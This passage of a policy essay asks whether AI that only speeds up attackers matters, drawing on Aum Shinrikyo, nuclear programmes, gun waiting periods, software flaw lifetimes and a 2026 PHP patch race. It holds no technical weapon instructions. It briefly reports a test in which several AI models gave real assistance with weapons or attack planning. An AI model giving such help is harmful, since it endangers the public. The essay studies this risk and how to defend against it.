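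The cult's chemical programme, which ran alongside the biological one, did produce a working weapon. Aum used it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people in total. The subway attack was rushed. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that the police would probably raid the cult, and ordered an attack. Members carried it out on 20 March, two days before the police raided Aum's buildings. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the expected raid prompted a premature attack that was far less destructive than it might have been. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the cult had been planning another attack for late 1995. By early May of that year, more than 300 of its members were in custody.

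The race formula assumes that every project either finishes or stops, but Aum attacked early with what it had. Suppose AI had put the cult eight months ahead of schedule. Because Aum attacked the subway even without AI, a test based only on whether an attack took place would count AI's help as mere time savings, even if the extra preparation had multiplied the number of deaths.

Aum's repeated recoveries give the objection some support. CNAS reports that Japanese police were "remarkably lax", and that even their occasional actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. Each time until 1995, the cult went back to work. But it didn't acquire a biological weapon, even though it had several years and plenty of money, and the police weren't looking for one.

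### Al-Qaeda's laboratories

Al-Qaeda's biological programme ended before anyone could find out whether it would work. When American forces entered Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September, they found laboratories where the group was researching chemical and biological weapons. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that by then it was "almost too late". Al-Qaeda had a large organisation, a friendly government and about five years in the country. It lost the laboratories in the invasion, and no biological attack followed.

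But a busy laboratory is weak evidence that a weapon is close. Aum's facilities were busy in 1990 too. Al-Qaeda's leaders also boasted. Bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had the material for a nuclear bomb, a claim Bergen considers almost certainly false. So al-Qaeda may have been a year or two from a usable biological weapon or on its way to a failure like Aum's.

The Islamic State had more people and more territory. Bergen says it had about 30,000 fighters, could tax a population larger than New York City's, and drew 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world. Its most ambitious chemical weapons effort ran from 2015 to 2017 and produced only crude weapons. Two years isn't long, but the group held territory only by fighting many enemies, and it could hardly have expected to keep its workshops undisturbed for ten years. That weakens the argument a supporter of the objection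 could make, that the group would have improved with more time.

### Seventeen attempts to build a nuclear bomb

State nuclear projects are a better test, because there are more of them and law enforcement is much less likely to stop them. People have been predicting for fifty years that nuclear weapons would get easier to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within 10 or 15 years even countries with comparatively little industry would be able to produce nuclear bombs without difficulty. In 1982 he suggested that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few by the end of the 1990s. The novelist Tom Clancy thought that a rich enough individual could build a hydrogen bomb in five to ten years.

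In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans quotes these predictions as examples of "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is no longer very hard and that more states will therefore inevitably do it. The objection is similar, except that it treats patience, rather than nuclear technology, as what makes success inevitable. To test proliferation determinism, Hymans listed every dedicated nuclear weapons project, meaning one where the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb, not just to explore the idea. The table shows how many years each project took to succeed, or how long it lasted before the state gave up.

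| Start of project | Succeeded, after years | Abandoned, after years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None |
| 1970 or later | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |

Iran's project, which began in 1985, was still undecided after 26 years when Hymans published his count in 2012.

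All seven of the early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten later ones, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans admits that the data are "hardly unimpeachable", since states hide when they start and what they intend, but he says the other available lists show the same trends.

The ten later projects ran for a combined 159 years, with three successes and six abandonments. That implies a completion rate of about 0.019 a year and a stopping rate of about 0.038, which gives a one in three chance of finishing under the race formula. The invented state laboratory in the earlier example had a 91 per cent chance. Its stopping rate, 0.025 a year, was fairly realistic, but its completion rate was 13 times too high.

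The early projects produced seven successes in a combined 53 years, about seven times the completion rate of the later ones. None of the early projects was abandoned, but they may have been no harder to stop. At the later projects' stopping rate, we would expect about two abandonments in 53 years, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of none. If the later projects had been stopped at the same rate but had worked at the earlier pace, 78 per cent of them would have succeeded instead of 33 per cent. Seventeen cases are too few for precise figures, but they fit the idea that slow projects fail because there is more time for something to stop them, even when the attacker is a state.

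China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after starting the project and three years ahead of its original target. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, during which the authorities sent many scientists to work on farms. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that if the project had only kept to its schedule, China would probably have had no bomb until after that decade of turmoil. The Cultural Revolution did disrupt China's concurrent nuclear submarine project. If Hymans is right, China's bomb was less inevitable than it now looks, because it depended on the project finishing about two years before the turmoil began.

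### Money did not buy good management

A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain why the later projects were so slow. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. According to Hymans, the countries that failed were on average considerably richer per person when they started than those that succeeded. He doesn't think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause either, because its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and the slowdown had already begun by then.

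He attributes this to management. Nuclear projects go well when scientists and engineers control their own work, and badly when political leaders interfere, reward flatterers and punish people for bad news. Most of the early projects were in states whose strong institutions discouraged leaders from interfering, while many of the later ones were under rulers who could do as they liked. China was an exception because General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put expertise above political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts.

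Libya is the clearest case of a programme that had resources but lacked competence. It bought a complete set of uranium enrichment equipment and blueprints for a bomb from the network of A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's programme. When Libya gave up after 33 years, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Khan had learned the work at a European enrichment company before Pakistan succeeded, but Libya had few people who could use his machines and documents. Hymans finds that foreign help greatly speeds up well-run projects but does little for badly run ones, and sometimes sets them back.

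Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons project faded away in large part because the people who could have built a bomb chose other work. President Tito ordered work on a bomb in 1974, after India's nuclear test. Many Yugoslav scientists had trained in Western laboratories, and thousands of the country's scientists and engineers, including several key members of Tito's original nuclear team, moved abroad for better careers.

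Biological weapons programmes have had similar trouble. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that making such weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a programme spends. She argues against the common belief that a state or terrorist group with enough motivation and resources can make them easily. Her evidence includes long interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. According to Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, she draws on the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. He writes that audiences at his talks almost always ask why nobody has carried out a large biological attack if the weapons are so easy to make, and that her book improved his answer, which he had never found satisfactory.

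Her explanation rests largely on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing a job and can't easily write down. Aum's chief biologist had trained in a related field, and Danzig said at the launch of his team's study that the work needs "a hands-on feel". A programme's members also have to pass this skill on to each other, and how well they can depends on how the programme organises them. Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, points out that secrecy makes this harder, because people can't teach colleagues they aren't allowed to talk to.

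Secrecy therefore lowers both rates in the race formula, because a group that hides well is harder to stop but also works more slowly. If the invented group of twelve halved its stopping rate by splitting into cells that never met, and this also halved its completion rate, its chance of finishing would stay at one in three. The groups that succeeded would take 32 months on average instead of 16. Secrecy improves a patient attacker's chance of finishing only if it slows the police proportionally more than it slows the work.

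The American and Soviet programmes fell short of expectations, but both produced biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley subtitles her chapter on the American programme "scientific progress, operational failure" and her chapter on the Soviet one "failed integration". Both superpowers judged their weapons by military standards, and a terrorist group that wants to cause panic or an epidemic may need much less than an army does. Her findings are good evidence that money doesn't guarantee a military weapon, but they don't show how often a determined state could make something that would satisfy a terrorist.

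### Which failures would more speed have prevented?

Saving time helps an attacker only if time is what they lack. The cases differ a good deal on this point.

Aum's chemical programme had a working weapon when it ran out of time in March 1995, with the police about to arrive. China's bomb project would probably have run out of time if it had been slower. In cases like these, speed alone could turn a failure into a success or a small attack into a large one. Al-Qaeda's biological programme may be another such case, if Harmouch is right about how far it had got.

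Aum's biological programme and Libya's nuclear one needed something other than more time. Libya had 33 years. Aum kept producing material that didn't work, and its leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara, according to CNAS. Doubling the pace of such a programme mostly doubles the number of failures. In the race formula, an attacker who lacks an essential skill has a completion rate of zero, and doubling that rate leaves it at zero. But help that supplied the missing skill could raise the rate above zero. The resulting success would count as newly enabled even if the attacker had unlimited time, so the objection would be wrong about it whether or not delay matters.

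Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa got their bombs without AI, as the objection predicts. AI could only have saved them time, but that might have mattered. North Korea started in 1980 and, by Hymans's count, first tested a bomb successfully in 2009. If it had worked twice as fast, it would have had a bomb around 1994, and its neighbours would have lost some 15 years without a nuclear-armed North Korea. Those years are a reason to reject the view that delay has no value.

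Lack of time and lack of skill can be hard to tell apart, because people with enough time can learn from their mistakes. Danzig and colleagues find that groups like Aum need time for trial and error. Bleek warns that more successful attacks may follow failed ones, and that future groups may be less inept. A supporter of the objection could argue that Aum would have learned to make biological weapons by 2005. But Aum would have had to notice its mistakes, and it attacked people with material that had already had no effect on mice in tests. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because an atmosphere of paranoia and fantasy is bad for scientific judgement.

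It would also require Aum to have stayed free for another ten years. Hymans considers a similar argument about Iraq, that Saddam Hussein's project would have succeeded eventually if nobody had interfered. He replies that a "what if" is only useful when it changes history a little. For Iraq's project to continue in secret for another decade, Saddam would have had to refrain from invading Kuwait, an invasion that came from his personality and political needs. He would also have had to keep believing in his scientists. Instead, he went to war before they had built a bomb, and when the bombing started his regime made top nuclear workers stay in their facilities as human shields.

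Terrorist groups have also disrupted their own weapons programmes through their other actions. Al-Qaeda lost its laboratories because it attacked the United States, and Aum dismantled its facilities for the first time after its leaders broke the law over land. People who are willing to commit mass murder tend to do other things that make enemies or attract the police. Anyone who forecasts that such a group will have ten undisturbed years is assuming that it will avoid doing those things.

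### Were the failures determined enough?

Supporters of the objection can reply that the attackers who failed were not truly determined, so perhaps their failures shouldn't count against it. Libya left its equipment in crates, which suggests its government didn't badly want a bomb. Iraq's efforts to revive its project after the 1991 Gulf War were half-hearted.

This is a fair point if we can measure determination before we know the outcome. Possible signs are an order from the top, a large share of the budget, and a return to work after a setback. Hymans's list already excludes states that only explored the idea, so he says the "they didn't really mean it" argument is more or less beside the point. Aum also meets any reasonable standard of determination. It spent millions, broke the law repeatedly, and returned to biological weapons after its first attacks failed and again after it dismantled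 its facilities.

The reply becomes circular when the failure itself is the only evidence that the attacker lacked determination. If we remove the six abandoned projects from the later group because the states gave up, and set Iran aside, the three remaining projects all succeeded. The success rate rises to 100 per cent only because this method would remove any project that failed.

Giving up after years of work also differs from never having been serious. According to Hymans, Iraq's scientists responded enthusiastically when Saddam first ordered a bomb, but lost their spirit later under his distrustful management. When attackers start out determined and lose that determination after nine years, that is one of the ways long efforts fail. Leaving such cases out of the count assumes that motives last.

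Hymans's theory also implies that a ruler's determination can make failure more likely. In a state with weak institutions, the more a ruler wants the bomb, the more he meddles in the project. Libya's leader wanted one for more than three decades and never came close to building it. In France, Pierre Mendès France made the decision to build a bomb in December 1954, and several of his successors as prime minister tried to ignore it. French scientists kept working and tested a bomb in February 1960, just over five years after the decision.

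A better version of the reply is that attackers who are both determined and competent will succeed eventually. This version is more plausible, and it isn't circular, because competence can be judged in advance, for example from how a state runs its other technical projects. But it covers far fewer attackers, and anyone who makes it concedes that some determined attackers fail because they aren't competent. The main question is then whether AI can supply competence, and knowing how much time AI saves no longer settles it.

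### Does AI change the lesson of the record?

Most of these programmes predate modern AI, so their record may be a poor guide to the future. Bergen takes this position in his September 2026 article. He argues that for 25 years fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction were mostly hype, and that they helped lead the United States into the Iraq war. Terrorists managed only crude weapons, he says, because the obstacles were so high. He now expects AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to lower those obstacles, and thinks terrorists will probably be able to make pathogens in ways that earlier groups could not.

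Bergen and supporters of the objection both expect determined terrorists to succeed in future, but they disagree about the past. The supporters think such attackers would succeed without AI, while Bergen says they failed for a quarter of a century. If he is right about the past and the future, AI will have enabled them to succeed where they previously could not.

His evidence is better about the past than about the future. He points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university. But Aum's scientists were well educated too, so a lack of education is unlikely to be what stopped earlier groups. He also cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that their AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people. That was a striking advance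 in design, but it came from a leading university with proper laboratories and experienced staff, which Aum and Libya couldn't easily get.

Two of his other examples concern what terrorists can get from AI now. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. These results are worrying, but the test measured the models' answers, not what a group could do with them. A Cambridge researcher interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that terrorists will use AI for practical work.

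Bergen also gives the warnings weight because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know the technology well, but they also have a commercial interest in describing it as powerful, so their warnings are weaker evidence than a test would be.

The failed programmes lacked some knowledge that a good adviser could supply, such as experience in a neighbouring field. AI looks more useful for that than for the hands-on work, equipment and institutional support that Olvera regards as the main limits in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, accepts that tacit knowledge has been the main obstacle but doubts that it will remain so as biotechnology advances.

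Bad management would be harder for AI to fix. Aum's biologists went ahead with their attack even though tests on mice had already shown that their material didn't work, so the same warning from an AI adviser might not have stopped them. But a small team that used AI in place of many specialists would have fewer people to manage and fewer rivals competing for the leader's favour. Hymans considered a similar idea in 2013, when analysts expected small groups of managers to avoid the troubles of a large bureaucracy by buying foreign parts and expertise. He was sceptical because poorly managed projects had made poor use of such help before. His evidence may not apply to AI that can carry out a long project with little supervision, which would be a different kind of help from imported machinery.

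Bergen ends with Thomas Schelling's 1962 warning about a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Twenty years later, Schelling suggested that a terrorist group might have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1990s, and none did. His warning is still a good reason not to treat Aum's failure as proof that the next group will fail. But since no group did what he forecast, it is just as reasonable to ask which obstacle a new technology removes before concluding that determined attackers will now succeed.

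## Do motives and openings last?

The longer a project takes, the more time there is for the attackers' motives to fade and their opportunities to pass. How fast either happens depends a good deal on the attackers and their target.

### Patience as a safeguard

Amodei concedes that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a biological attack, and that such an attack might not appeal to them anyway. The attacker could easily catch the disease, couldn't choose the victims, and wouldn't get to act out the military fantasies that attract many violent people.

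He replies that ideologically driven terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, do invest the time. They are a different kind of attacker, so both points could be right. Disturbed individuals may nearly always give up on a project that takes months, while committed members of an organisation nearly always carry on. Amodei gives no figures for either group, but researchers have studied both, though mostly not with weapons projects in mind.

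### What happens when a crisis passes

Some of the best evidence on how long a violent intention lasts comes from suicide prevention. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This suggests that most of them needed only to get through the crisis, but the passing of time may not explain the whole result. The people in the study may have been more hesitant than those whom nobody managed to stop, and some presumably got treatment afterwards.

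British suicides fell sharply when a common method disappeared. In the early 1960s British homes used a coal-based gas that contained poisonous carbon monoxide, and suppliers gradually replaced it with safer gas. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas had accounted for roughly 2,300 of the 1963 deaths, or somewhat over 40 per cent. The total fell by about 2,000, so most people who would have used gas seem not to have switched to another method, although they had unlimited time to do so. This is evidence against displacement, at least for people in a crisis.

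Handgun waiting periods are a closer comparison because they concern harm to others and the only obstacle is a delay. These American laws make buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they receive a handgun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted such laws with changes in other states. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. They did not significantly change homicides by other means, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

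States that adopt waiting periods might differ from others in ways that also affect violence, so Luca and colleagues separately studied the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to impose a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998. The estimate was again 17 per cent. The results for suicide were weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent in the main analysis, but the effect did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, and some versions of the analysis suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

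A waiting period delays a gun purchase by up to a week but doesn't change who may own a gun, so by the reasoning of the objection it should achieve nothing. Many killers presumably already had a gun and never had to wait, so the 17 per cent drop understates the law's effect on those who did.

These findings apply well to someone who wants to attack in a burst of anger, but badly to the choice between a two-year project and a four-year one. A crisis that lasts hours or days ends long before either project does, so anyone still at work after two years must have another kind of motive.

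Righetti's assumption about perseverance similarly implies that losing motivation is mostly a danger in the first few months. It makes the number of people left after t years proportional to 1/t, so each remaining person's rate of giving up is 1/t per year. That rate is 4 per year after three months, 0.5 after two years, and 0.25 after four years.

On the same assumption, if AI cut a project from six months to one week, 26 times as many people would last to the end, provided the curve holds for such short times. The work would also be short enough to finish during a personal crisis. So the protection that Amodei considers flimsy could be fairly strong while the work takes months, then disappear quite suddenly when AI shortens it.

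### Why people leave terrorist groups

Committed terrorists lose their motivation too, but usually more slowly and for different reasons. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers blamed their departure on a change in their beliefs less often than on disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with leaders or other members, dislike of their daily tasks, or burnout. A long weapons project seems likely to cause several of these problems, since it involves years of secret and often tedious work without results.

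Terrorists who write memoirs are not typical. In a later study of the same books, Altier and colleagues found that returning to terrorism after leaving was fairly common, at rates comparable to reoffending among ordinary criminals. This makes sense if most of those who left still believed in the cause, because someone who is merely exhausted may recover.

An organisation can also survive the loss of members. The official American inquiry into the 11 September attacks found that some of the men al-Qaeda had picked to take part backed out, at least one after contact with his family. The plot went ahead with others. Amodei is right that the hijackers were patient, but al-Qaeda's ability to replace those who backed out also mattered.

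The longer a project runs, the more people it has to replace, and the greater the risk of exposure. Suppose each member of the invented group of twelve has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The group would have to replace about ten people over four years, but only five over two. Everyone who leaves still knows the secret, and every replacement means approaching someone new, which in the American records was associated with much lower odds of success. If each change of personnel carries a 5 per cent chance of exposing the project, the group has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding exposure over four years and a 77 per cent chance over two. Some losses that appear to be due to arrests may therefore begin with a member losing motivation.

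Whole organisations can give up violence as well. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki examined 268 groups that had ended since 1968 without splintering. About 43 per cent had moved into ordinary politics, slightly more than the 40 per cent that police and intelligence work had ended. The IRA, which told Thatcher after the Brighton bombing that it only had to be lucky once, formally ended its armed campaign in 2005.

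That was 21 years later, though. If an organisation drops its violent aims after 20 years on average, at a constant rate, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for two years and an 82 per cent chance of keeping them for four. The possibility that its leaders lose their motive therefore makes such a group only slightly more likely to stop during a single project. The objection is nearly right about organisations that can recruit safely and most wrong about people acting alone.

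### How long a software flaw stays usable

Some openings close no matter how determined the attacker is. Researchers have measured this best for software flaws. A hacker can use a flaw only until the target installs the software maker's fix, called a patch, or until a routine update happens to remove the faulty code.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses private records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 tools for exploiting zero-days. On average, a flaw remained usable and publicly unknown for an estimated 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After finding a usable flaw, hackers took a median of 22 days to build a working tool.

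The table uses this average to calculate the chance that a particular flaw is still available when the attacker needs it, assuming that flaws disappear at a constant rate. The last column uses an invented average of one year.

| How long the attacker must keep the flaw | Average life 6.9 years | Average life 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 56% | 2% |
| Two years | 75% | 14% |
| 22 days | 99% | 94% |

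With the 2017 average, a team that built a four-year plan around a single flaw would lose the flaw nearly half the time, and finishing in two years would make that much less likely. But a sensible team would do the slow parts first and look for a flaw near the end. It would then need the flaw to last only a few weeks, and AI that shortened that period would hardly matter. The older evidence on secret flaws therefore supports the objection fairly well.

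Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes Ablon and Bogart's data as small and possibly unrepresentative, and points out that they measured how often flaws become public, not how often a rival finds the same flaw in secret. How long an opening lasts also depends on the target. RAND found that mobile phones get minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories and power stations.

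The figures may also be out of date. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of flaws in a year. But on the same day in August 2026, the security company Calif and the AI developer OpenAI independently reported the same fault in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The company Wiz reported another way to exploit it 13 days later, according to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT.

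One case can't establish a new average, especially since several teams were searching the same popular software. But if AI helps many people find the same flaws, each flaw will stay secret for less time. If flaws stayed secret for one year on average, a plan that depends on keeping one secret for four years would almost certainly fail.

### The race to patch PHP

How long the opening lasts changes greatly once a flaw becomes public. Defenders learn that they need to install the patch, but attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixes. The attackers then have to build an attack before their targets update.

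In October 2026 PHP faced an unusually large race of this kind. Its developers had seen signs of the problem in 2024, after an outside security audit. @IT reports that nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time, and that the developers couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". By early August 2026, Calif's researchers had developed a working attack using AI tools and their own expertise.

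The researchers kept their work secret while PHP's developers prepared a patch, planned for 22 October. Details leaked a couple of days early, and the developers moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes two companies that were watching the attackers. Amazon traced one attempt back to 17 October, four days before the announcement, and found demonstration code from about 12 hours before the patch. Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that night.

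Attackers who took the 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data would have been far too late to catch a careful target. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the leaks saved the PHP attackers much of the work, but it shows how little time attackers can have.

Suppose a bank installs the patch one day after its release. An attacker who needs three days to prepare will fail, while one who needs six hours has 18 hours to use the flaw, though both may be equally skilled and determined. If AI cuts the preparation from three days to six hours, the time saved is tiny compared with an attacker's whole career, but it determines whether this attack succeeds.

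Speed matters much less against careless targets. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites figures from the security company Censys showing that more than half of some 50 million exposed PHP servers still hadn't installed the patch four weeks after its release. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported. An attacker who will accept any victim could take months and still find millions of vulnerable servers. Saving time helps an attacker most against the well-defended targets that a determined attacker is likely to care about.

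Defenders did fairly well in this race. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Researchers had given PHP's developers about ten weeks' notice, Cloudflare had switched on its own protection about nine hours before the announcement, and many organisations took their websites offline until they could update. Experts told ITPro that the attack was also harder to carry out on real systems than in a demonstration, so the patches were only part of the reason for the low number of break-ins.

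The count may still rise. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded a security company, told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Cybernews reports that hackers with suspected links to China used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government. The objection is strongest for capable attackers like these, but we can't tell from this episode whether they would have got in another way.

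### Does delay help if the attacker never gives up?

The opening for an attack can also narrow because society gets better at preventing attacks or coping with them. Delay is then useful even against an attacker who never gives up and never gets caught.

Suppose the invented group from the start, which attacks in year two with AI and in year four without it, is certain to attack either way. If vaccines, emergency planning and better detection reduce the expected harm from such an attack by 15 per cent a year, the attack in year four does 28 per cent less harm than the one in year two. Withholding AI then reduces the harm even though it doesn't prevent the attack. If defences don't improve, the only benefit of delay is two more years without an attack. If the attackers' methods improve faster than the defences, delay could even make the attack worse.

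*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in April 2025 by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, builds a strategy around this kind of delay. Toner accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and that some people will try. But she thinks it would be a mistake to try to keep such AI from them indefinitely. The first system with a given ability may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls meant to stop this spread would have to become more and more invasive, and would work less and less well.

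Like people who raise the objection, Toner expects attackers to get the help eventually, but because the technology spreads, not because attackers are patient. She also reaches a different conclusion about delay. She calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best AI models into security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

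Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can temporarily hold back a new ability, for instance by keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. A company that withholds help with weapons is holding back an ability, and on her argument this can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker forever.

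Her argument depends on people using the time. The PHP developers had about two years between the first warning and the emergency. Tom's Hardware reports that the repair repeatedly stalled and restarted over months, partly for lack of money and staff. After Calif's report, they finished it in about ten weeks. The two years of delay therefore achieved rather little, though the ten weeks may have prevented a disaster. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Nine months later, Amodei wrote that the United States still had no federal rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

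Delaying attackers may also help defenders less in biology than in computing. Amodei expects only limited help from biological defences, because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise very quickly on a large scale. He is more hopeful that defence can keep up with attack in computer security. But some biological preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't depend on a fast response, so delay still has some value there.

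Toner admits that her strategy could fail because the buffer may be too short or the preparations too hard. If AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't like society's chances. Fast progress leaves fewer months of delay, but a defender who is behind schedule may also need each month more.

### Waiting for the next opening

Supporters of the objection can answer that a patient attacker who misses one opening will wait for the next. Much evidence from computer security supports them. On 19 November 2026, four weeks after the emergency, PHP's developers patched 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ablon and Bogart concluded that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target."

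New flaws are also coming to light much faster. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026) quotes the security researcher Jerry Gamblin, who calculated that the public register of software flaws took 18 and a half years to reach its first 100,000 entries but gained 100,000 in 322 days in 2026. Not all of these are useful to attackers. The new PHP flaws, for example, affected only unusual set-ups. Publication also tells defenders what to repair, so the faster pace could mean that attackers' stocks of secret flaws are shrinking.

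Waiting works when it costs little. RAND estimated that a programme to keep at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, partly because the flaws the weapons rely on keep disappearing. If the programme keeps exactly five, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. A large state can easily afford this. A criminal gang with $1 million, the budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, can't, but it could still wait for other people to publish flaws and then attack whoever is slow to update.

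An attacker who gets in quickly can then wait. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion article, warns that a patch doesn't cancel passwords and access keys that intruders have already taken, and that criminals often use them weeks later. An attacker who was a few hours faster in October could therefore have access in December. This helps patient attackers only if they got in before the opening closed.

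The attacker's earlier work must also remain useful. A hacking team that misses one flaw keeps its skills, equipment and knowledge of the target, but people plotting against a particular summit or visit may have to start again almost from nothing, and some opportunities never recur. Aum, for instance, rushed its attack because it expected a police raid and could not count on another chance afterward.

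Even if openings recur forever, waiting doesn't help an attacker who is always too slow to use them. Suppose a new flaw appears once a year and the target always repairs it in ten days, but the attacker needs 20 days to prepare. The attacker will miss every opening. If AI cuts the preparation to eight days, the attacker can succeed at the next one. Saving 12 days therefore enables a success that even unlimited patience would not have produced.

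Real targets are less consistent. If the repair takes ten days on average but varies at random, with a constant chance of repair each day, the slow attacker has about a 14 per cent chance of success at each opening and a 77 per cent chance of at least one success in ten openings. An attacker who needs only ten days with AI's help has a 37 per cent chance at each opening and a 99 per cent chance over ten. The objector's answer is then largely right for anyone who can wait ten years. But the slow attacker needs five openings for a better than even chance, while the fast one needs two, so the slow attacker has to keep the money and people in place and the plan secret for three more years.

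## Does AI shorten the steps that matter?

The examples so far mostly assumed that AI doubles the speed of a whole project. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the gain can be small. Suppose a project takes 36 months, six of them for planning, and AI cuts the planning to one month. The project still takes 31 months, 14 per cent less than before. Even if planning took no time, the other steps, perhaps laboratory work or getting equipment, would still take 30 months.

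In general, if AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − f) + f / k

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a computer. Here, a group that needs 36 months on average, with a stopping rate of 0.5 a year, has a 40 per cent chance of finishing before it stops. Faster planning raises that to 44 per cent, whereas halving the time for the whole project would raise it to 57 per cent.

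If the group does its planning while it waits eight months for equipment to arrive, finishing the plan early could also save no time. But good advice can shorten the practical work by preventing failed attempts. If the other 30 months consist of ten three-month attempts, advice that reduces the number needed to seven saves nine months, which is more than the group would save if planning took no time.

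The step that most limits an attacker depends on the weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up their development, while access to materials does more to hold back nuclear and radiological ones. An AI adviser can't supply uranium, but a lack of skill can also hold back a nuclear program. Libya had much of the equipment it needed and still lacked the skill to use it.

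### Beginners in a real laboratory

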